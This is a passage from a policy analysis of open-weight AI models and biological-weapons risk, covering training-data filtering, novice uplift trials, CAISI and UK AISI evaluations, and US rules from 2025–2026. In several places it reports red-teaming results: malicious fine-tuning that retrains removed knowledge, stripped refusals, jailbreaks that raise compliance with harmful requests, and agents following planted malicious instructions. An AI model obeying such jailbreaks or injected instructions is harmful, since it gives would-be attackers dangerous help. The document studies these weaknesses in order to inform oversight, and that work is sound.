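The results may differ for several reasons. OpenAI had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with, so the filtering may have had an effect that a comparison with o4-mini couldn't reveal. Halving the biology in the training data also leaves a lot of it, and a model trained on an important fact ten times instead of twenty will probably still learn it. Finally, gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of O'Brien's models, and Casper and colleagues write that it's unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive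 filtering.

The tests also differed in that OpenAI gave its tuned model a web browser, while O'Brien's main attacks tried to train the knowledge back into the weights. Search is probably the most serious practical weakness of filtering, because a filtered model can still use a document that contains the missing information. Models trained on biological data pose another problem for filtering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that one protein model could often reconstruct hazardous proteins that its developers had left out of its training data.

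Filtering training data is still the most promising safeguard for open weights, at least against people who would rely on information contained in the model itself. It does not affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

### From written answers to laboratory work

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve with either language models or the internet alone. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

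Laboratory results are far less impressive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial they ran between June and August 2025. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

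So few people finished that the trial could only have detected a very large effect on this outcome. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, with ten people finishing in the AI group and five in the control group, the difference could have been due to chance. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

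That range becomes much wider when several tasks are combined. If a procedure required four such tasks, each independent of the others, multiplying the chance of success at each task by 1.4 would nearly quadruple the chance of completing the procedure. The low end of the range would cut that chance by 70%, and the high end would multiply it by 47. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer, but it can't show whether they helped a little or quite a lot.

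The trial also doesn't cover the models of late 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, open models would have reached the level of the trial's closed ones around the start of 2026, so the result applies fairly well to the open models of that time. Newer models can do more of the computer work themselves. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could make a start on choosing and operating specialised biology software. This could reduce the expertise someone needs to design a weapon, though it wouldn't help them with the hands-on lab work.

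### Two readings of the evidence

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that AI models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons. They think safety tests give false reassurance by treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that someone can break a technical project into elements a model can describe, and that much of the supposedly tacit knowledge can then be given as ordinary instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and report that the models gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

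This fits the written tests well but is harder to reconcile with Hong's trial, where only about one in twenty participants finished despite having newer models and a working laboratory. Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that they are writing about motivated people, who would keep going for longer than one summer. But the Norwegian made his bomb by 2011, long before language models were useful, so his success suggests that a determined amateur can learn hard technical work, but also that he didn't need AI to do it. A case picked because the man succeeded also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

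The opposing view is that a lack of materials and hands-on skill still stops nearly everyone from carrying out a biological attack. A 2024 RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. Guerra leans toward this view. She calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, and told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But she also said in a 2026 RAND statement that AI is already lowering the barriers to an attack.

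The trial's low completion rate supports this view about skill but provides no evidence about materials, since the participants didn't have to obtain their own. But more than half of the beginners managed the cell-growing task without AI, and they should have done worse if hands-on skill were such a large barrier. The view also applies mostly to the present. The skill barrier will shrink if models get better at explaining what went wrong, and the materials barrier is only as strong as synthesis screening, which still has gaps.

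The second reading fits the 2025 evidence better, but it describes the average novice. The danger comes from the few who would get furthest. About nine people in the trial finished the workflow. If a model made those nine faster or more reliable but did nothing for the other 144, that would be worrying, and the main result wouldn't show it.

### What one more release adds

The more alarming reading gives a developer a better excuse to publish. If Brent and McKelvey are right about Llama 3.1 405B, the kind of guidance they fear has been available for anyone to download since July 2024, and releasing another equally capable model adds little risk.

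In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developer rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited" and compares Beam with twelve open models. These include gpt-oss-120b and Muse Glimmer, which OpenAI and Meta had defended by comparing them with earlier open models. The developer asked the models its knowledge questions without giving them any tools, so the results may understate what someone with a browser could get.

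The first open model that clearly reaches High would add more risk than one that only matches its predecessors, because the same help currently comes from closed models with filters and monitoring. Nobody has measured how much more, but AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a rough estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025). He estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty". This figure averages rare disasters over many years, so a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people would give the same number.

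Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the benefits of releasing such models outweigh the harms, because open models reduce larger risks later on, above all the risk of people losing control of AI systems. He is unsure enough about those benefits that he wouldn't campaign for the releases. Someone who gave the benefits less weight could accept his estimate of the deaths and still conclude that the models should stay closed.

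## How the federal government treated open models after the Plan

### The official response to gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the White House published the AI Action Plan. It was the kind of model the White House had asked for, a strong open one from an American company. Alongside it, OpenAI published the results of a test estimating how much help a hostile user could get from the model in biology. The White House, the Commerce Department and CAISI have made no known public statement about the test.

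In July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts to discuss how its systems might help with biodefence, according to *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, a Jerusalem Post article relaying Washington Post reporting. It isn't publicly known whether anyone there brought up the company's upcoming open release.

CAISI used gpt-oss mainly as a baseline for evaluating Chinese models. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December. In the second comparison, gpt-oss beat Kimi on one of two hacking tests but scored 71.2% against Kimi's 83.8% on the science questions in GPQA. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period. These results are useful for judging competition with China, but they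 don't show what someone could make gpt-oss do after malicious fine-tuning.

### Federal money and purchasing

On 14 August 2025 the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, to build open models for scientists. Nvidia contributed another $77 million, for a total of $152 million over five years. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, so outsiders can check what biology data its models were trained on, which they can't do with gpt-oss. The award came from a programme for mid-sized research infrastructure with a long selection process, so the project was almost certainly under way before the Plan. The award is also small compared with the cost of a single leading model.

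Federal purchasing helped closed models at least as much as open ones. The day after gpt-oss came out, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, a closed product, for $1. In September, GSA cleared Meta's Llama models for federal use. It did not need to negotiate a price because anyone can download Llama for free.

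The Plan asked NTIA to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models, but NTIA does not appear to have announced a programme or a budget for doing so.

A year later, a White House strategy on technology and national security also left out open weights. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of them or of open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages, although AI is one of the strategy's 15 critical areas and has 12 subfields. The omission is only weak evidence that the White House had lost interest, because the strategy is largely about military strength, its lists aren't meant to be complete, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

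### CAISI's evaluations of open models

The Plan called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. From autumn 2025 to summer 2026, CAISI's published evaluations of open models were mostly about competition with China.

| Model | Published | What CAISI measured | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, political bias, adoption | Not among the key findings |
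| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | General and hacking ability, security, safeguards | Willingness to answer only |
| Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | 23 July 2026 | Hacking | Not tested |

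CAISI set the pattern with its evaluation of DeepSeek. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks and concluded that DeepSeek was behind in performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

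The gap between 94% and 8% matters to a company that wants to offer its customers a chatbot, but much less to an attacker who has the weights and can remove the refusals. The comparison therefore measures how safe each model is for its legitimate users, not which would be more useful to someone planning harm.

CAISI did test scientific ability, which has some bearing on biology. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months, twice the average lag between open and closed models that Epoch AI found that spring. The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject:

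| Test, score in percent | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking problems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 |
| Science reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79 | 74 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 96 | 90 |

Both science tests cover physics, chemistry and biology. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains in calculating the lag, so a wide gap in hacking and software could mask a narrower one in biology. The science scores are also near the top of the scale, particularly on GPQA, which leaves less room for the models to differ. High exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model can troubleshoot lab work.

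### The biology test of GLM-5.2

CAISI first reported testing an open model for biological misuse in July 2026. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. By then, OpenAI had begun treating its leading models as High capability in biology.

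CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, with and without publicly known jailbreaks. Other AI models judged whether each answer complied fully with the request, and CAISI also measured how many of the relevant keywords the answer contained. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so jailbreaking it wouldn't help an attacker much.

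CAISI notes that this test measured whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate. A confident, detailed answer that was completely wrong would have counted against the model as much as a correct one. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, and it calls its results a lower bound because users can remove those refusals.

The American models in the comparison included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are closed, and CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them. Some of the difference between these models and GLM-5.2 may therefore come from GLM-5.2 being open rather than Chinese. Muse Glimmer or gpt-oss would have been a better comparison for separating these two effects.

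CAISI was well placed to run a harder test because it had downloaded GLM-5.2 and was running it on its own servers. It could have removed the model's refusals and checked the accuracy of its answers with help from government biologists, and it may have done so privately. A government could reasonably keep secret a detailed account of how a freely available model could help someone make a weapon, although a rating alone, of the kind OpenAI and Meta publish, would reveal little. By then, CAISI had still not publicly reported any result on what an open model could do in biology with its safeguards removed.

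### The June 2026 order and Kimi K3

In 2026 the administration became more interested in testing models before release, mainly because of concerns about hacking. In April Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding computer vulnerabilities, and it strictly limited who could use the model. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and says the government would review models before their public release.

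The Plan had left that timing open, although it matters most for models that nobody can recall.

Six weeks after the order, on 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. That was three points below the best closed American model and six above GLM-5.2. Investors started to doubt how long the American lead would last.

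The British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3 before anyone could download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

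The assessment covered only hacking. The testers say Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests, which may be why biology is missing, though they don't say they would otherwise have included it. CAISI also could not have delayed the Beijing company's release if it had found something alarming. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights were released.

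### The argument over restrictions

The administration was divided over Moonshot's K3. Rogin and Frankel reported that the US government was considering restrictions on American firms' access to Chinese open models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had signed the Plan's introduction, accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips illegally and of training on the outputs of American models without permission. Both accusations concerned how Moonshot had made K3 and were unrelated to the model's knowledge of biology.

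The technology industry quickly defended open weights. On the day of Kratsios's accusations, more than 200 start-ups wrote to him and to Lutnick opposing a ban (The Indian Express, *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*). Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others published a joint letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 32 signatories, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). On 27 July, more than 30 companies formed an alliance to strengthen support for open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*).

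OpenAI's position was unclear. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) placed it with Anthropic among the companies lobbying for more restrictions, while TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that it had signed the letter against them. OpenAI sells closed models and also publishes open ones, so it could sincerely want some restrictions and oppose others.

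The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. According to Xinhua's summary, the letter responds with an argument about hacking, saying that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, that defenders therefore need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams working on an open model can find and fix its weaknesses.

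The case for open weights is a good one in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can write a patch and send it to millions of machines within days, but it doesn't carry over well to biology. A model that helps an attacker make a virus may also help a scientist design a vaccine, but the vaccine then has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, which takes months at best, and the attacker doesn't have to wait. Open models could still help biodefence in slower ways, such as improving the software that screens DNA orders. But officials who had accepted the case for open weights in cybersecurity would have needed a separate one for biology.

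### The exemption of 4 August

On Tuesday 4 August, White House officials met technology companies to go over the framework for the reviews that Trump had ordered in June. Two news organisations then reported that the framework would not cover open-weight models. Dahlkamp and colleagues, writing for POLITICO, cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and said that officials had announced the decision at the meeting. The same people may have talked to both news organisations. The White House had not published the framework, and Bloomberg reported that it might never do so.

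Bloomberg presented the decision as sparing China's open models. POLITICO reported that it applied to open models in general, and that the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By POLITICO's account, a new gpt-oss would be exempt, as would a new Kimi.

No official explained the exemption on the record. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest when he told a security conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished writing it. His argument against regulation explains why the programme is voluntary, but a voluntary programme could easily include open models too.

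The better reasons for leaving out open models have to be inferred. Moonshot and DeepSeek were unlikely to submit their models to an American government programme, so including open models would in practice have burdened only American developers, whom the administration wanted to help. Once an open model is published, CAISI can download it without permission. POLITICO also noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, so a government with few testers might sensibly start with the strongest models. Bloomberg pointed out that the decision came less than two months before a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, but did not report that diplomacy had influenced it.

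Being able to download a model later offers little reassurance about biological weapons, because nobody can reverse the release. The lag behind closed models is also little reassurance, since Epoch AI and CAISI estimate it at only four to eight months. The exemption therefore removed from review the models for which an early result was most useful.

The framework's scope may be a bigger gap for biosecurity than the exemption. POLITICO described the framework as a way of vetting cybersecurity risks. If that is accurate, a review of an American open model would have checked its ability to hack and might not have covered pathogens. Ending the exemption would add biological review only if the programme also tested for biological risks.

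Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, and Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him. Anthropic would gain commercially if open competitors became slower or more expensive to release, but his proposal would also bind Anthropic, and the risk it addresses doesn't depend on his motives. Just Security, a law and policy site, published a similar argument for testing standards that would apply to any model, American or foreign, open or closed. Its list of measurable faults includes jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary, but not biological knowledge. According to the site, NIST can publish such standards but can't make them binding.

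Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. Bloomberg could not establish whether his proposal was part of the same effort. The administration still publicly supported open models in late November.

### Who was working on biosecurity at the White House

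Biology may have come up so seldom because few people at the White House had the job of raising it. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post report, three former officials said that about 30 people worked on biological security there by the end of Joe Biden's term. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. After Trump returned to office, his administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked exclusively on biosecurity.

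The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit at the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that had dealt with biological threats. It reopened the pandemic office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but experts told the Post that this was not enough.

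A White House official replied that the administration's commitment on AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing", and cited the AI Action Plan as part of more than a year's policy work. The official did not answer questions about staffing. Some signs of recovery had appeared by August 2026. One unnamed person said OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies several times on biological risks. POLITICO had also reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. In November the government finally issued its new rules on buying synthetic DNA.

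Staff numbers are a crude measure, because a small team with the president's attention can do more than a large one without it. Under Biden, when the team was at its largest, NTIA recommended against restricting open models, so a bigger team would not necessarily have opposed them. But the Plan called for the government to build expertise in testing models for biological risks, which is harder to do while losing the people who understand those risks.

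### The September Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's summary gives four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
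- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the internal team and the auditor.

In this document, the White House asked model developers to address biological threats. Crowell & Moring does not report any provision on open weights, although every signatory except Anthropic has published open-weight models.

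The commitment to monitor models during deployment is difficult to apply to open-weight models, because other people run them. The more likely reading is that "deployment" means only the company's own services, in which case the commitment ends when the weights are released. Under a broader reading, a company would break its promise whenever it published weights that it couldn't monitor afterwards. That would turn the Accord into a ban on open releases, which nobody seems to have intended.

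The other commitments could do more. An auditor could check whether a company had tested a tampered copy of its model before release and whether anyone had acted on the result. But the auditor assesses only the controls that exist, and each company decides whether those include a tampering test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to decide whether the test should be required. The Accord sets no deadline for turning its commitments into law and suggests only that this may make sense "over time".

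Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three officials responsible for competition and consumer protection, defence research and the federal workforce. They have 120 days to consult companies, religious organisations and others and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due about 1 February 2027. The mandate is broad enough to include open weights and biological weapons. None of the four leads a health or biosecurity agency, and Clayton's office is among those that had lost their biological threat staff.

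### The House report on Chinese open models

Congress took up open models as a question of dependence on China. On 29 April 2026, two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, announced an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. By then, Garbarino's committee was also asking whether the United States had an adequate open-weight strategy of its own, so that companies would not have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

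The chairmen published their report, with 12 recommendations, around 20 November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and no longer letting federal cybersecurity grants pay for them. The chairmen found that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy and that no American open model matched them on both price and performance. That is a poor result for the Plan, which 16 months earlier had aimed to ensure that America had leading open models.

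Uren (2026), writing for the national security site Lawfare, quotes a report's recommendation for a national open-weight initiative. It would be a much larger version of what the Plan began, combining public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models, guaranteed federal demand, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. He thinks this is one of the report's best ideas because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as hoped. He notes that in August 2026, 60% of American users' requests through the routing service OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

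Neither account of the report mentions biological risk. Uren finds even the report's treatment of security "a bit handwavy", since it warns that the risks are growing as Chinese models improve but that ordinary evaluations might not detect them. The committees were mainly concerned with what a Chinese model might do to the company that uses it. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would not stop a person from using an open model to plan an attack.

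The proposed initiative would still affect biological risk. Shared evaluation facilities could give small American developers tampering tests they can't easily afford, and a condition on public computing power could require them to use those tests. Training on frontier models' outputs could instead increase the risk. If an open developer trained on many answers from closed models that OpenAI treats as High capability in biology, some of that ability could pass into weights anyone can download, unless someone first removed the dangerous biology from the answers.

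On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the group made an economic argument, that open models lower the cost of AI and benefit companies in every sector. The start-ups had given much the same reason when they wrote to the administration in July, fearing a ban. By December the House chairmen were asking for limits on Chinese models in sensitive places and public money for American ones, so the trade group and the committees had less to disagree about than their headlines suggest.

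## Rules that could limit open release, applied to real cases

A release rule would determine which models nobody should publish, whereas Congress debated whose open models Americans should use. Officials, companies and researchers have proposed several such rules, and this section applies each one to two cases. The first is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after judging that even a maliciously fine-tuned copy was below High capability in biology.

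The other case is hypothetical. An American company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue wants to publish the weights of a model it trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale at which some laws start to apply. After malicious fine-tuning, the model gives novices real help in creating known biological threats, so it has reached High capability. No open model has reached that level yet.

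### The Commerce Department's 2024 plan

In its July report on open weights, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring without mandatory restrictions. It judged that the evidence at the time didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule out future ones. Under the report's *Recommendations* chapter, the government would collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting once a threshold was passed.

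NTIA wanted officials to watch closed models for early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before a dangerous ability appears in any open model. Open models are estimated to lag by four to eight months in general ability. If the same lag holds for biology, that is very little time for a government that, by NTIA's account, couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

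The strictest action on NTIA's list was a complete ban on distributing a model. The government could also allow public access only through a hosted service, require a licence before release, or make hosting sites remove restricted weights. NTIA considered these actions justified only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit.

In the weapons example in NTIA's *Appendix*, officials ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If an average adult could do it with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the only option is to restrict models. If it would take someone with a specialised master's degree or doctorate, the government does nothing. When the materials are easier to buy, officials can choose between restricting the model and restricting the materials. They could therefore respond to the imagined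 High model by tightening the rules on synthetic DNA and allowing the model's release.

NTIA meant the example only as an illustration, and its plan is a procedure for making a rule. The advantage is that the rule can change with the evidence. But someone has to set the thresholds, and no agency is known to have published any.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled some model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wanted to keep the most advanced models and chips away from hostile governments. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a company to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for some trusted destinations. The control covered closed models trained with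 more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

BIS gave biological weapons as one of its reasons for the rule, warning that a model trained on chemical or biological data could supply "protocols and troubleshooting information" to people without expertise. But it required no licence for open weights, citing NTIA's report and its own general practice. So a company might have needed permission to copy its weights to a server in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide. This makes some sense if the concern is theft by a rival government, since there is no need to steal weights that are freely available, but very little if the concern is a novice misusing a pathogen.

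Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration was rescinding it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that officials had orders not to enforce the rule and a formal notice of rescission was still to come. The rule would have allowed the open release of both gpt-oss and the High model, because it exempted published weights however dangerous they were.

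### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". These controls work by stopping transfers, but once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can pass them on. The controls also face a legal obstacle, because American export regulations generally don't cover technology or software that someone has made public without limits on redistribution.

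A 2020 rule keeps export controls on ready-to-print computer files for guns even when someone posts them online. Commerce could presumably write a similar rule for the weights of dangerous models, but it would do little good unless it applied before the first upload.

Export controls have more effect before a model's weights are published. They can limit who buys the chips needed to train a large model, where a company stores unpublished weights, and who uses a closed model. On 12 June 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to make its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam writes that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

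According to Lawfare, Commerce was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model itself. The order was an unpublished letter. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and that Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

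Harvard Law Review describes the June order as an "is informed" requirement, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The department could try to stop the High model with a similar letter in the days before publication, on the grounds that a public upload gives the weights to foreigners. The company would reply that publication puts the weights outside the regulations. That argument is untested, and settling it after the upload would make little difference.

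Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free speech problem. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* notes that some people think the First Amendment protects sharing weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it's unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Such protections usually mean clear standards, a quick decision and access to a court. The June letter was a poor model in this respect. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, a July 2026 opinion article in Hindustan Times, complains that Washington was in effect licensing frontier models with "no statute, published standard or appeal process".

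### Letting developers decide

The AI Action Plan leaves the decision about open release to the developer. The best argument for this is that the alternative concentrates power. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, warns that a few closed models become single points of failure and that outsiders can't always detect when those models go wrong. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues against bans on Chinese open models and calls for regulators to focus on "conduct, not code", which means pursuing people who misuse a technology instead of banning it. It compares the present alarm to the US government's resistance to strong encryption in the 1990s.

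Punishing misuse works fairly well against fraud, where the police can catch the offender and a court can order compensation. It works badly against someone willing to start a pandemic, because the harm would be enormous before any trial began and prison may not deter them.

Leaving release decisions to developers also lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which the company had flagged as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nothing required DeepSeek to check.

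Letting each developer decide whether to release its model remains risky even if every developer is careful. If ten companies each have a model that ought to stay closed, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A rule that leaves the decision to the developer would have allowed the release of gpt-oss, and would also allow the release of the High model unless the company changed its mind.

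### Judging a release by what it adds

ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* traces the marginal-risk approach to a December 2023 Stanford policy brief, led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and later condensed in *Science*. A marginal-risk rule would allow any release that adds little danger beyond what already available tools pose, so a company could release a model if an equally capable one were already freely available.

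OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the comparison was "based on a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Each of those models then became part of the baseline for the next release.

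Whether the rule stops the release of the High model depends on the baseline. Compared with what an attacker can actually use, the release adds a lot, and the rule should stop it. A developer could claim that the release adds nothing new because closed models at that level already exist, but those models have filters and monitoring. Once any developer anywhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model, though, the same rule would allow the next release.

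Fixing the baseline at a particular date would slow this down. If every developer in 2027 had to compare its model with the open models of January 2026, ten small advances would count as one large one. But the rule could then stop a developer from releasing capabilities that are already publicly available.

### A fixed limit on capability

An absolute threshold doesn't change with what competitors release. The developer picks a level of danger in advance and doesn't publish any model that reaches it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework has a rule of this kind for models that give significant uplift, and the paper on intolerable risk thresholds argues for fixed limits on similar grounds. If the limit is High capability, gpt-oss passes because OpenAI rated it below that level, and the imagined model fails.

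It is hard to measure whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss depended on how the company weighed conflicting test results, and a threshold that lets the developer weigh the results isn't very different from letting the developer decide. The threshold would also have to apply to a tampered copy of the model with a web browser and other tools.

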